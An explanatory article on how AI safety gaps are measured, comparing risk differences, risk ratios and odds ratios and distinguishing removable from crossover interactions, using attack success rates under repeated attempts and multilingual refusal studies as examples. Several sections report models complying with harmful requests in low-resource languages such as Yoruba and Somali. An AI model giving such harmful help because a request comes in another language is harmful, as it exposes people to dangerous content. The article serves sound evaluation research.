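# Widening AI safety gaps and the scale used to measure them

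## What it means to say that a safety gap widens

AI safety researchers often compare two groups, such as two languages, two sets of users or two models, and then compare them again under a stressor. A stressor is anything that makes safe behaviour harder or risk higher, such as repeated attack attempts, a longer input or compression of the model to save memory. Many studies report that the gap between the groups widens under the stressor. Whether it widens depends partly on how the researcher calculates the gap, because subtracting one rate from the other can give a different answer from dividing them. Psychologists and epidemiologists ran into this problem decades before large language models existed.

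Recent examples measure quite different things. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows as models get larger. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested reading accuracy, and found that the gap between the languages with the most and the least text on Wikipedia rose from 11 to 34 percentage points as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word-pieces a model reads). In the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, an attacker's chance of success rose from 0.6% with one attempt to 6.5% with fifteen against the earlier Claude Fable 5, but only from 0.1% to 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The difference between the two models therefore grew from 0.5 to 5.5 percentage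 points, which a reader would probably call a widening gap, although Anthropic does not.

### What a safety test counts

In a safety test, an AI system responds to a set of prompts, usually requests that it should refuse or handle with care. A judge then marks each response as safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another AI model. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons whose score is the percentage of responses marked unsafe, so 30 unsafe responses out of 1,000 make a score of 3%.

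Some tests count refusals instead. Anthropic gave its models 61 prompts asking for malicious code and similar help, and ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 610 responses per model. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time, or about 551 times. If every other response counts as unsafe, the unsafe-response rate is 9.7%. But a refusal is not quite the same as a safe response, and a system that refused every request would get a perfect score on these prompts. Anthropic therefore ran another 61 prompts that the model should help with.

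The success rate in a test of attacks depends on whether the total counts attempts or scenarios. In one set of coding tests in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the same runs included at least one success in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%.

People take the attack success rate on 61 prompts as evidence of how the system handles requests of that kind in general. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats such a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and asks when it makes sense to compare two such estimates. First, the underlying probabilities have to be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug is better, however many patients it enrolled. Second, each rate has to be a valid measurement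 of its probability, which depends heavily on the judge.

MLCommons designed AILuminate's automated judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, so it wrongly marks many safe ones as unsafe. If a judge makes that mistake more often in Hindi than in English, the results will show a gap between the languages even if the system being tested behaves identically in both.

### Two groups, two conditions

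The simplest study of a widening gap compares two groups under two conditions, which gives four rates. The four rates below are fictional. Group A could be a set of prompts in one language, and group B the same prompts in another. The stressor could be a long document placed before each prompt.

| Unsafe-response rate | Without stress | With stress |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 40% |
| Group B | 20% | 60% |

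A gap compares the two groups' rates under one condition, so each column of the table has its own gap. The size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it. For example, AILuminate's top grade, Excellent, requires an unsafe-response rate of at most 0.1%, but every other grade depends on the system's rate divided by that of a reference system. Two systems can therefore each be two percentage points above their reference and get different grades. If the reference rate is 1%, a system at 3% gets the lowest grade, Poor, because its rate is three times as high. If the reference rate is 20%, a system at 22% gets a Good, because its rate is only 1.1 times as high.

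A safety gap that changes under stress is an example of what statisticians call an interaction. The medical reporting guideline *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* explains the term with the contraceptive pill and an inherited mutation that affects clotting, each of which raises the risk of a blood clot in the veins. There is an interaction if the pill's effect on that risk differs between women with the mutation and women without it. The guideline notes that this effect can be measured as a difference between risks or as a ratio of risks, and whether there is an interaction can depend on which is used. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) therefore discusses interaction on both an additive scale, which uses differences, and a multiplicative scale, which uses ratios. In a safety test, there is an interaction if the stressor shifts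 the two groups by different amounts on a stated scale.

The usual way to put a number on it is the difference-in-differences, which is the gap under stress minus the gap without stress. Write A₀ and A₁ for group A's rates without and with stress, and B₀ and B₁ for group B's. In percentage points,

difference-in-differences = (B₁ − A₁) − (B₀ − A₀).

For the language gap that Kim and colleagues reported, this is 34 − 11 = 23 points. A result of zero means that there is no interaction on this scale. The terms can also go in another order:

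difference-in-differences = (B₁ − B₀) − (A₁ − A₀).

This is the stressor's effect on group B minus its effect on group A, and it always equals the first version. So on a fixed scale, "the gap widened" and "the stressor moved group B further" mean the same thing.

Economists use the method to evaluate policies, and they too have disagreed about which scale to use. After Oregon capped the interest on payday loans, the researcher Zinman took the change in the share of Oregon survey respondents who answered "yes" to a question and subtracted the corresponding change in neighbouring Washington. *Is There Statistical Evidence that the Oregon Payday-Loan Rate Cap Hurts Consumers?* (2009) reanalysed the survey using each state's proportional change instead, because the two states sometimes started from different levels. According to that paper, the two methods should roughly agree when the samples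 are large, the starting rates are similar and about half the answers are "yes". Safety tests often don't meet the last two conditions, because the groups are usually of interest for their different starting rates and unsafe responses may be rare.

### Odds and logarithms

Researchers often work with odds as well as differences and ratios of rates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Group A's unsafe-response rate without stress is 10%, so its odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11, which means one unsafe response for every nine safe ones. A rate of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and the odds grow without limit as the rate approaches 100%.

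The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which one has to raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to get that number. Group A's odds are about 0.11, which is roughly *e* to the power of −2.2, so the logarithm of its odds, or its log-odds, is about −2.2. Logarithms are useful because they turn multiplication into addition. Doubling any odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. Log-odds are zero at a rate of 50% and have no upper or lower limit.

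The log-odds scale matters because logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, uses it. Each coefficient is an effect on the log-odds, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains, and the model adds these effects together. A researcher who fits a logistic regression to the four rates and reads off the interaction term has therefore chosen the log-odds scale, perhaps without noticing.

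### Two questions in one word

When we ask whether the gap between groups A and B widened under stress, "widened" can mean two things, and they may require different calculations.

One question is about harm: how many more people get an unsafe response because of the stressor, and does the increase fall more heavily on one group? This is about counts. Five extra percentage points across a million requests mean 50,000 more unsafe responses, and it makes no difference to that number whether the rate went from 1% to 6% or from 50% to 55%. (Getting from a test rate to real people takes another step, since the test prompts have to resemble what people actually ask. MLCommons had contractors write AILuminate's prompts and did not use conversations with real users.)

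The other question is how strongly the stressor affects each group. A developer might want to know whether long inputs weaken a model's safety training more in one language than in another, because that would point to something to fix. For this question, a rise from 1% to 6% could well be a larger effect than a rise from 50% to 55%, because unsafe responses become six times as common in the first case and only a tenth more common in the second.

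This second question assumes that there is something behind the rate for the stressor to act on. Statisticians call it a latent quantity, a property that researchers don't observe directly but want the measured rate to reflect. In a safety test, it might be the system's resistance to harmful requests. In a simple model, each prompt has a certain strength, and the response is unsafe whenever that strength exceeds the system's resistance. The unsafe-response rate is then the share of prompts that are stronger than the resistance. Two systems can therefore differ in resistance and still have the same rate, if no prompt in the set is strong enough for one and too weak for the other.

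Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give an example where the two questions have opposite answers. They simulated data on 10,000 remote and on-site employees of a company that tries out a mentoring program to stop people from quitting. Mentoring corresponds to the stressor, except that it lowers the quitting rate. The latent quantity is an employee's propensity to quit, which one might think of as job dissatisfaction, and a logistic regression places it on the log-odds scale.

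| | Quit without mentoring | Quit with mentoring | Change in rate | Change in latent propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 4.5% | 1.1% | −3.4 points | −1.46 |
| On site | 46.0% | 32.1% | −13.9 points | −0.59 |

Whether mentoring worked better for remote or on-site employees depends on the scale used to measure its effect. Per hundred people, it prevented about fourteen resignations on site and only three or four among remote staff. But calculated from the same four resignation rates, the reduction in the underlying propensity to quit was more than twice as large among remote staff.

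Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision the company has to make. If it wants to keep as many people as possible now and can't mentor everyone, it should mentor the on-site staff. But if the high quitting rate on site came from a pandemic that is about to end, the on-site figure of 13.9 points is a poor guide to next year, and the company may do better to mentor remote staff, whose dissatisfaction responds more to mentoring. An AI developer faces a similar choice between protecting the users who get the most unsafe responses today and finding out which group's safeguards the stressor damages most.

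The figures for the latent propensity depend on an assumption about the curve that connects dissatisfaction to quitting. Rohrer and Arslan knew the exact curve because they simulated their data, but nobody knows the corresponding curve for a real AI system's resistance to harmful requests. A researcher who reports that a stressor acts more strongly on one group is therefore also making a claim about the curve's shape, and Rohrer and Arslan complain that psychologists rarely state this claim.

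## Differences, ratios and odds ratios can give opposite answers

Rohrer and Arslan got two answers from one set of resignation rates by bringing in a latent quantity. But the rates alone can also give conflicting answers, because there are at least four common ways to compare them. Write A and B for the unsafe-response rates of groups A and B under one condition. Then

- risk difference = B − A
- risk ratio for unsafe responses = B / A
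- risk ratio for safe responses = (1 − B) / (1 − A)
- odds ratio = [B / (1 − B)] / [A / (1 − A)]

We call the two risk ratios the unsafe ratio and the safe ratio. If the groups have the same rate, the difference is 0 and every ratio is 1. The further the difference is from 0, or a ratio is from 1, the larger the gap.

In the fictional example from the previous section, stress raised group A's unsafe-response rate from 10% to 40% and group B's from 20% to 60%. The four measures give the following results.

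| Measure | Without stress | With stress | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 60 − 40 = 20 points | widens |
| Unsafe ratio | 20 / 10 = 2.0 | 60 / 40 = 1.5 | narrows |
| Safe ratio | 80 / 90 = 0.89 | 40 / 60 = 0.67 | widens |
| Odds ratio | 0.25 / 0.11 = 2.25 | 1.5 / 0.67 = 2.25 | stays the same |

A researcher could correctly report from these four rates that the gap doubled, shrank or didn't change, depending on the measure. The safe ratio is below 1 because group B gets fewer safe responses than group A, and it moves further from 1 because the shortfall grows from 11% to 33%.

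The odds ratio stays at 2.25 because it combines the two risk ratios. Rearranging its formula gives

odds ratio = (B / A) ÷ [(1 − B) / (1 − A)] = unsafe ratio / safe ratio.

The odds ratio is 2.0 / 0.89 without stress and 1.5 / 0.67 with stress. Stress cut both risk ratios by exactly a quarter, so the odds ratio stayed the same. In real data, the two risk ratios would rarely change by the same proportion, so the odds ratio would usually change too.

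### Counting safe responses or unsafe ones

Suppose the researcher counts safe responses instead of unsafe ones. Without stress, the difference changes from 10 points to −10, and the odds ratio changes from 2.25 to 1 / 2.25, or 0.44. Readers can reverse both changes without knowing the underlying rates, but they need the rates to convert a risk ratio. An unsafe ratio of 2.0 corresponds to a safe ratio of 0.89 if the unsafe rates are 10% and 20%, 0.99 if they are 1% and 2%, and 0.18 if they are 45% and 90%.

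Medical researchers have argued about this since at least 1958, when Mindel Sheps asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether to count the living or the dead. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that the ordinary risk ratio can also lead to impossible probabilities. If a stressor pushes group A's rate above 50%, the unsafe ratio can't stay at 2.0, because group B's rate would have to exceed 100%. So a strong enough stressor will lower the unsafe ratio, whatever it does to either group's safeguards.

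A safe ratio below 1 doesn't have this problem. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows Sheps's title, argues that this ratio should stay stable across settings when a treatment raises the risk, under certain assumptions about how the treatment works. The equivalent for AI would be a stressor that turns a fixed share of otherwise safe responses unsafe. In the fictional example, the stressor does this to 30 of every 90 safe responses in group A (a third) and 40 of every 80 in group B (half). By this measure, it affects group B more. But it also quadruples group A's unsafe-response rate and only triples group B's, which suggests that it affects group A more.

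The same conflict appears in real data. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (Shannin and Brumback, 2021) compares the death rates of COVID-19 patients in Mexico and Italy. Mexican patients were 8.33 times as likely to die as Italian patients among people in their forties, but only 2.39 times as likely among people in their sixties. The odds ratio also fell, from 8.93 to 2.86. But the difference between the death rates rose from 6.6 to 14.7 percentage points. Italian patients were 7.1% more likely to survive than Mexican patients in the younger group, and 19.7% more likely in the older one. So the gap between the countries shrinks with age if we use the ratio of death rates or the odds ratio, and grows if we use the difference in death rates or the ratio of survival rates.

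### Why at least one measure has to change

It is easy to prove that the difference and the unsafe ratio can't both stay constant, except in trivial cases. Write r for the unsafe ratio, so that B = rA. The difference is then

B − A = rA − A = (r − 1)A.

Now suppose that r is the same with and without stress. The difference is (r − 1)A₀ without stress and (r − 1)A₁ with it. If these are equal, then

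(r − 1)(A₁ − A₀) = 0,

so at least one of the two factors is zero. If r = 1, the groups have the same rate as each other in both conditions. If A₁ = A₀, the stressor has no effect on group A, and since B = rA, it has no effect on group B either. (The proof assumes that group A's rate isn't zero, because otherwise the ratio doesn't exist.)

The same argument applies to the safe ratio, s. The difference equals (1 − s)(1 − A), so s and the difference can't both stay constant unless the groups are identical or the stressor has no effect.

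So if two groups differ and the stressor has an effect, the gap is certain to change on some scale. VanderWeele and Knol therefore call the statement that an interaction exists on some scale "relatively uninteresting", since it only means that both factors have some effect. In their example, risks rise from 2% to 5% in one group and from 7% to 10% in another. The difference between the groups stays at 5 points, but the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.0. A safety researcher would find a substantial interaction in these numbers by comparing ratios but none by comparing differences.

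The formulas also show which way the measures tend to disagree. In the usual case, group B has the higher unsafe-response rate and the stressor raises both groups' rates. The difference is (r − 1)A, and A goes up, so if the unsafe ratio r grows or stays the same, the difference has to grow. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, prove the corresponding result for disease, that if two risk factors multiply each other's effects, their joint effect is more than the sum of the separate ones. Similarly, if the difference grows or stays the same, the safe ratio has to move further from 1, because 1 − A goes down. Neither rule works in reverse. For example, when the difference grows, the unsafe ratio can rise, fall or stay the same.

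We can see how wide the zone of disagreement is by keeping three of the fictional rates and varying the fourth. Without stress the groups are at 10% and 20%, and with stress group A is at 40%. The gap stays the same if group B's rate under stress is

- 46.7%, according to the safe ratio
- 50%, according to the difference
- 60%, according to the odds ratio
- 80%, according to the unsafe ratio.

All four measures show a wider gap above 80%, and none does below 46.7%. In between, at least two measures conflict or one shows no change. At 70%, for example, every measure except the unsafe ratio shows a wider gap.

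Shannin and Brumback prove that the two risk ratios are enough to check for a conflict. If both show a change in the same direction, the difference and the odds ratio must show it too. They also drew four rates at random a million times, and the two risk ratios agreed in about five sixths of the draws. Those draws include cases where the measures can't disagree, because the groups swap places or the stressor helps one group and harms the other. If we leave those cases out, the same mathematics implies that the two risk ratios disagree half the time. Real studies aren't random draws, as Shannin and Brumback acknowledge, so neither figure is an estimate of how many published findings would flip.

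Conflicts are less common when unsafe responses are rare. With all four rates below 10%, all the measures Shannin and Brumback studied agreed in about 91% of draws. At low rates the safe ratio is close to 1, so dividing the unsafe ratio by it gives an odds ratio nearly equal to the unsafe ratio. Similarly, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) note in *Interpretation of interaction* that when the probability is small, a logistic regression with no interaction on the log-odds scale is close to a model where the factors multiply. But the ratios and the difference can still conflict at low rates, as the example from VanderWeele and Knol shows.

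### An exception for odds ratios

The difference and the odds ratio can stay constant even when the groups differ and the stressor has an effect. Suppose stress raises group A's unsafe rate from 20% to 60% and group B's from 40% to 80%. The difference is 20 points and the odds ratio is 2.67 in both conditions, but the unsafe ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.33 and the safe ratio moves from 0.75 to 0.50.

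This works because the rates under stress are a mirror image of the rates without it. Group B's unsafe rate under stress (80%) equals group A's safe rate without it, and group A's unsafe rate under stress (60%) equals group B's safe rate without it. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" inverts the odds ratio, and swapping the two groups inverts it back. Shannin and Brumback state the condition as two pairs of rates, each pair adding up to 100%, here 20 + 80 and 40 + 60. There is no other exception, because for a given difference and odds ratio, the equation for group A's rate is quadratic and has at most two solutions, which are the two mirror images.

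More combinations of rates keep the gap constant on some measures than on others. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) treats every possible set of four rates as a point in a four-dimensional space, and calculates the volume of the region where each measure stays constant. The region is smallest for the difference and largest for the odds ratio. This gives some support to a common belief among medical statisticians that differences vary more between studies than odds ratios do.

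### Language gaps in refusal rates

Language models often answer harmful requests that they would refuse in English when the requests are in languages with little text online. Researchers have measured this gap with different formulas. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) divides one refusal rate by another, while *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one attack success rate from another.

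Faruna tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages, and on matching requests in English. The score, which Faruna calls Refusal Centroid Drift, is

1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English).

If a refusal counts as a safe response, this score is one minus the safe ratio. A score of 0 means the model refuses as often as it does in English, and a score of 1 means it never refuses.

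Gemini refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. The formula gives the four African languages scores of 0.39, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.61. But Faruna reports 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, which are the differences from the English rate. Faruna also writes that the model lost 55% of its refusals in Igala, but it lost 55 of 90 percentage points, or 61%.

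This mistake doesn't change the ranking of the languages, because they all share the same English rate, but it could easily change a ranking of models. If one model's refusal rate falls from 90% to 45% and another's falls from 20% to 10%, the formula gives 0.50 for both, while subtraction gives 0.45 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

The study also has weaknesses that a different formula would not fix. Each language had 14 requests, so a single response changes its rate by about 7 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Yoruba and Igbo. Faruna detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so a refusal written in Yoruba could count as compliance. The English requests were blunt, while many of the others used a cultural setting such as folklore or a historical drama, so the wording changed along with the language.

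In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) ran a much larger test, with 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages on three open-weight models. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was a refusal, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages, such as Swahili and Khmer.

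The models failed to refuse 12.1% of the time in high-resource languages and 56.1% of the time in low-resource ones, a difference of 44 points. The ratio of low-resource to high-resource rates is 0.50 for refusals and about 4.6 for non-refusals, so one could write that refusals halve or that non-refusals more than quadruple. The odds ratio, at about 9.3, makes the gap look larger still.

For a single pair of rates, the difference, ratio and odds ratio describe the same gap in different ways. The choice between them matters more when we compare the three models. In this table, the ratios compare low-resource languages with high-resource ones, and the odds are of a non-refusal.

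| Model | Refusal rate, high- to low-resource | Difference | Refusal ratio | Non-refusal ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% to 28.8% | 56.8 points | 0.34 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% to 32.5% | 51.0 points | 0.39 | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% to 70.3% | 24.2 points | 0.74 | 5.4 | 7.3 |

Gemma has the smallest language gap by the difference, the refusal ratio and the odds ratio, but the largest by the non-refusal ratio. It failed to refuse only 5.5% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, and dividing by such a small number produces a large ratio, even though Gemma refused far more low-resource prompts than the other two models did.

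A small denominator also makes the ratio sensitive to the judge's mistakes. When Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 responses in low-resource languages, the judge's labels matched theirs 92.5% of the time, but 32 of its 45 mistakes were non-refusals labelled as refusals. They didn't check high-resource languages in the same way. If the judge had missed two percentage points of Gemma's non-refusals in those languages, the true rate would be 7.5% instead of 5.5%. With the other rates unchanged, Gemma's difference would shrink only from 24.2 to 22.2 points, but its non-refusal ratio would drop from 5.4 to 4.0, from the largest of the three to the smallest.

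### Non-refusal is not the same as harm

A model can fail to refuse a request and still give no harmful help, for example because it didn't understand the question. So a non-refusal ratio of 4.6 doesn't mean the models did 4.6 times as much harm in low-resource languages.

Anyanwu and colleagues measured harm directly. They compiled 400 harmful requests in English, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin (a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages), and gave all 1,200 prompts to six models. Native speakers marked whether each response was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt. The results come from a sample of 2,160 responses. The attack success rate is the share of all prompts that led to a harmful response, and the "Cross-Lingual Safety Gap" is the rate in Yoruba or Pidgin minus the rate in English.

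The table below gives their results for Yoruba, along with the score that Faruna's formula would give for the same refusal rates.

| Model | Refusal rate, English to Yoruba | Faruna's formula | Attack success, English to Yoruba | Difference | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% to 1% | 0.98 | 18% to 41% | +23 points | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% to 0% | 1.00 | 16% to 31% | +15 points | 31% |
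| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% to 55% | 0.20 | 13% to 6% | −7 points | 92% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% to 1% | 0.97 | 13% to 1% | −12 points | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% to 0% | 1.00 | 34% to 11% | −23 points | 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% to 0% | 1.00 | 60% to 25% | −35 points | 28% |

Faruna's formula gives Aya 101 and Llama 3.1 8B the worst possible score because they never refused in Yoruba. But they gave far fewer harmful responses in Yoruba than in English, so subtracting attack success rates makes them look safer in Yoruba. The two studies' measures differ here in what they count (refusals or harmful responses) as well as in whether they subtract or divide.

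Neither number shows that these models are good at handling harmful requests in Yoruba. Llama 3.1 8B understood 8% of the prompts, and some of its responses simply repeated the prompt. Aya 101 sometimes produced stock phrases unrelated to the request. Anyanwu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how often a model understands a language alongside any measure of refusal or harm. GPT-4o Mini is more worrying because it understood most of the Yoruba prompts, almost stopped refusing, and gave harmful responses more than twice as often as in English.

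The attack success rates for Nigerian Pidgin are easier to interpret than those for Yoruba, because most of the models understood Pidgin much better. For Pidgin, the rate rose from 16% to 31% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 28% for Qwen3 32B. Both gaps are 15 percentage points, but Qwen3's is larger as a ratio, at 2.2 against 1.9 for Llama.

Other researchers have scored refusal and harm separately. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a judge assesses both whether the assistant refused and whether it produced something harmful. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, sorted responses to 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali into refusals, compliance and unclear output, which includes text that is incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. Aya-23-8B refused 83 prompts in English and 5 in Somali, a gap of 78 percentage points. But it also complied with fewer prompts in Somali, 4 compared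 with 17 in English. The other 91 Somali responses were unclear.

Gemma-2-9B had the smallest refusal gap of the four models that Dahir tested. It refused all 100 prompts in English and 60 in Somali, and complied with 10 of the rest. The ratio of its compliance rates is undefined because it complied with none of the English prompts. Dahir reread the 30 Somali responses counted as compliance across all four models to see whether they made sense. Nine were coherent Somali, all from Gemma.

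## Removable and crossover interactions

Each measure in the last section amounts to putting the rates on some scale and subtracting one from the other. The odds ratio compares log-odds, and the unsafe ratio compares the logarithms of the unsafe-response rates, because log(B / A) = log B − log A. There are infinitely many other scales, so nobody can check them one at a time. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, used the mathematical theory of measurement to separate the interactions that exist on every reasonable scale from those that disappear on some scale. With two groups and two conditions, the order of the four rates is enough to determine which kind an interaction is.

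### Recall rates and memory

Loftus wrote about memory experiments, in which researchers typically show people a list of words and record what share they can recall later. According to Loftus, this share interests researchers only because they hope it reflects something they have theories about but can't observe, such as how much information a person has stored.

Some function therefore has to connect the stored information to the recall rate, and most theories don't specify it. They usually imply only that more information means more recall, and there is no general reason to expect the relationship to be linear. So the recall rate might be any monotone transformation of the stored information, which keeps scores in the same order but can stretch or compress the distances between them. The transformation has to be strictly monotone because, as Rohrer and Arslan point out, a function that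 gave everyone the same score would erase every interaction. Loftus concludes that a finding about memory is safe only if it holds for every such function.

Suppose people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall is better in condition 1 at both times, and it falls further in condition 2. A researcher might conclude that memory is better in condition 1, fades with time, and fades faster in condition 2. The first two conclusions hold if recall is any increasing function of memory, but the third depends on which function it is. Loftus drew four possible functions, a straight line and three curves. Forgetting was faster in condition 2 with the straight line and one curve, equally fast in both conditions with another curve, and faster in condition 1 with the last.

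Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example from Loftus. Over a distance of 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. The same 10 km/h increase therefore saves different amounts of time, even though anyone who knows either the speed or the travel time can calculate the other.

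Their main example is about forgetting. People study some words five times and others once, and try to recall them after a few hours or after two days. For convenience, Wagenmakers and colleagues assume that

recall rate = 1 − e^(−(information / 50)⁶),

where the units of information are arbitrary. This is an S-shaped curve. The table below uses it to calculate the information lost in two fictional experiments, with recall rates chosen to show the same patterns as theirs.

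| | Recall after a few hours | Recall after two days | Fall in recall | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, studied five times | 95% | 65% | 30 points | 9.6 units |
| Experiment 1, studied once | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 7.2 units |
| Experiment 2, studied five times | 99.95% | 83% | 17 points | 15 units |
| Experiment 2, studied once | 83% | 23% | 60 points | 15 units |

Experiment 1 has an interaction in the stored information but not in the recall rates, and Experiment 2 has the reverse. If this curve were the true one, a researcher who saw only the recall rates would be wrong about memory in both experiments.

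The problem can arise even when the outcome is exactly what the researcher wanted to measure. *Buy three but get only two*, by Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), describes a fictional study of runners who register for a 5 km race either three months or one week ahead. Some run with a friend, which adds one training session a week in both groups, from two to three among late registrants and from four to five among early ones. The extra session cuts the late registrants' time from 30 to 25 minutes, but the early registrants' only from 23 to 22. The times are measured accurately, and the interaction comes entirely from the diminishing returns to training.

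### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

In a safety test, the latent quantity might be the system's resistance to harmful requests, and the unsafe-response rate takes the place of the recall rate. An interaction between group and stressor is removable if some monotone transformation of the rates eliminates it. With two groups and two conditions, such a transformation exists if one group has the higher rate in both conditions and the stressor moves both groups' rates in the same direction.

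To prove this, suppose that group B has the higher unsafe-response rate in both conditions and that stress raises both rates. Then A₀ is the lowest of the four rates, B₁ is the highest, and A₁ and B₀ are somewhere in between. We need an increasing function f that makes the gap the same with and without stress:

f(B₁) − f(A₁) = f(B₀) − f(A₀).

Rearranging gives

f(B₁) = f(A₁) + f(B₀) − f(A₀).

We can pick any values for f(A₀), f(A₁) and f(B₀) that keep those three rates in order, and use the equation to calculate f(B₁). This works as long as f(B₁) comes out highest. It does, because f(B₀) is greater than f(A₀), which makes the right-hand side greater than f(A₁), and f(A₁) is greater than f(A₀), which makes it greater than f(B₀). Joining the points with straight lines, and extending the line at both ends, gives a value of f for every other rate. If group A has the higher rates or the stressor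 lowers both, we can relabel the groups or the conditions and use the same proof. (It is close to one that Geoffrey Iverson wrote as an appendix to the paper by Garcia-Marques and colleagues.)

If f(B₁) is slightly larger than the equation requires, the gap widens under stress, and if it is slightly smaller, the gap narrows. So whenever a change of scale can remove an interaction, another can reverse it. If the gap is constant on one scale, it widens on some scales and narrows on others, provided that the groups differ and the stressor has an effect.

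The fictional rates from the first section meet the conditions of the rule. Stress raised group A from 10% to 40% and group B from 20% to 60%. Log-odds is one scale that removes the interaction:

| Log-odds of an unsafe response | Without stress | With stress |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | −2.20 | −0.41 |
| Group B | −1.39 | 0.41 |
| Gap | 0.81 | 0.81 |

With the other three rates fixed, the four measures in the last section can give different results about whether the gap widened only if group B's rate under stress is between 46.7% and 80%. If we allow every monotone transformation, the results differ for every rate above 40%. Even if group B's rate rose to 99%, the gap would be constant on some scale.

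But a scale that exists mathematically may not be plausible. To remove the original interaction, we have to treat the step from 40% to 60% as equal to the step from 10% to 20%, which is what log-odds does. To remove the interaction with group B at 99%, we would have to treat the step from 40% to 99% as equal to the step from 10% to 20%, and it is hard to see why that would be true of a system's resistance to harmful requests. An interaction therefore counts as "removable" even if only a very odd scale would remove it.

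Wagenmakers and colleagues suggest checking whether a pattern holds on several plausible scales, such as the rate itself and its log-odds. Garcia-Marques and colleagues also recommend this, but warn that the check isn't conclusive because the true scale may not be among those the researcher tried.

Knowing something about the shape of the curve can also rule out some possibilities. Loftus shows that if the curve always flattens as it rises, a gap that widens in percentage points as the rates go up must also widen in the latent quantity. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped is no more helpful than knowing only the order, because an S-shaped curve gets steeper before it flattens. In the simple model from the first section, the curve is S-shaped if the prompts' strengths follow a normal distribution.

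### Crossover interactions

Suppose stress raises group A's rate from 10% to 40%, as before, but raises group B's only from 20% to 30%. Group B has the higher rate without stress and the lower rate with it. So f(B) − f(A) is positive without stress and negative with it for any increasing function f, and the two gaps can't be equal. No monotone transformation can remove this kind of interaction, which is called a crossover interaction. The same argument applies if stress raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, even if the same group has the higher rate throughout.

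In this example, stress affects group A more than group B on every scale. The difference goes from 10 points to −10, the unsafe ratio from 2.0 to 0.75, and the odds ratio from 2.25 to 0.64. But whether the gap between the groups got bigger still depends on the scale. It stayed at 10 points, but it shrank in terms of odds, because group B's odds were 2.25 times group A's without stress and group A's were only 1.56 times group B's with it. In terms of safe responses, the gap grew slightly, because the safer group's rate was 12.5% higher than the other group's without stress and 16.7% higher with it.

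A gap widens on every scale only if the new gap contains the old one. Suppose stress lowers group A's rate of unsafe behaviour from 20% to 10% and raises group B's from 30% to 50%. The gap now runs from 10% to 50%, which includes the original 20% to 30%, so it is larger however we stretch or compress the scale. A stressor that raises both groups' rates can't do this if the groups differed to begin with. Since stressors are supposed to make safe behaviour harder, most findings that a safety gap widened are probably removable.

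The refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured include one removable interaction and one crossover interaction. Gemma refused more harmful prompts than Llama or Qwen in both high- and low-resource languages, and all three models refused less in low-resource ones. The interaction between language and model is therefore removable when we compare Gemma with either of the others, so Gemma's language gap could be the largest on one measure and the smallest on another.

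Qwen refused more prompts than Llama in high-resource languages but fewer in low-resource ones. This crossover means that the switch to low-resource languages affected Qwen more on any scale, and all the measures in the last section showed this. The crossover is fragile because it depends on leads of 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points, which are small enough for the automated judge's mistakes to matter. Loftus notes that a sample can show a crossover when the true rates don't have one, and vice versa.

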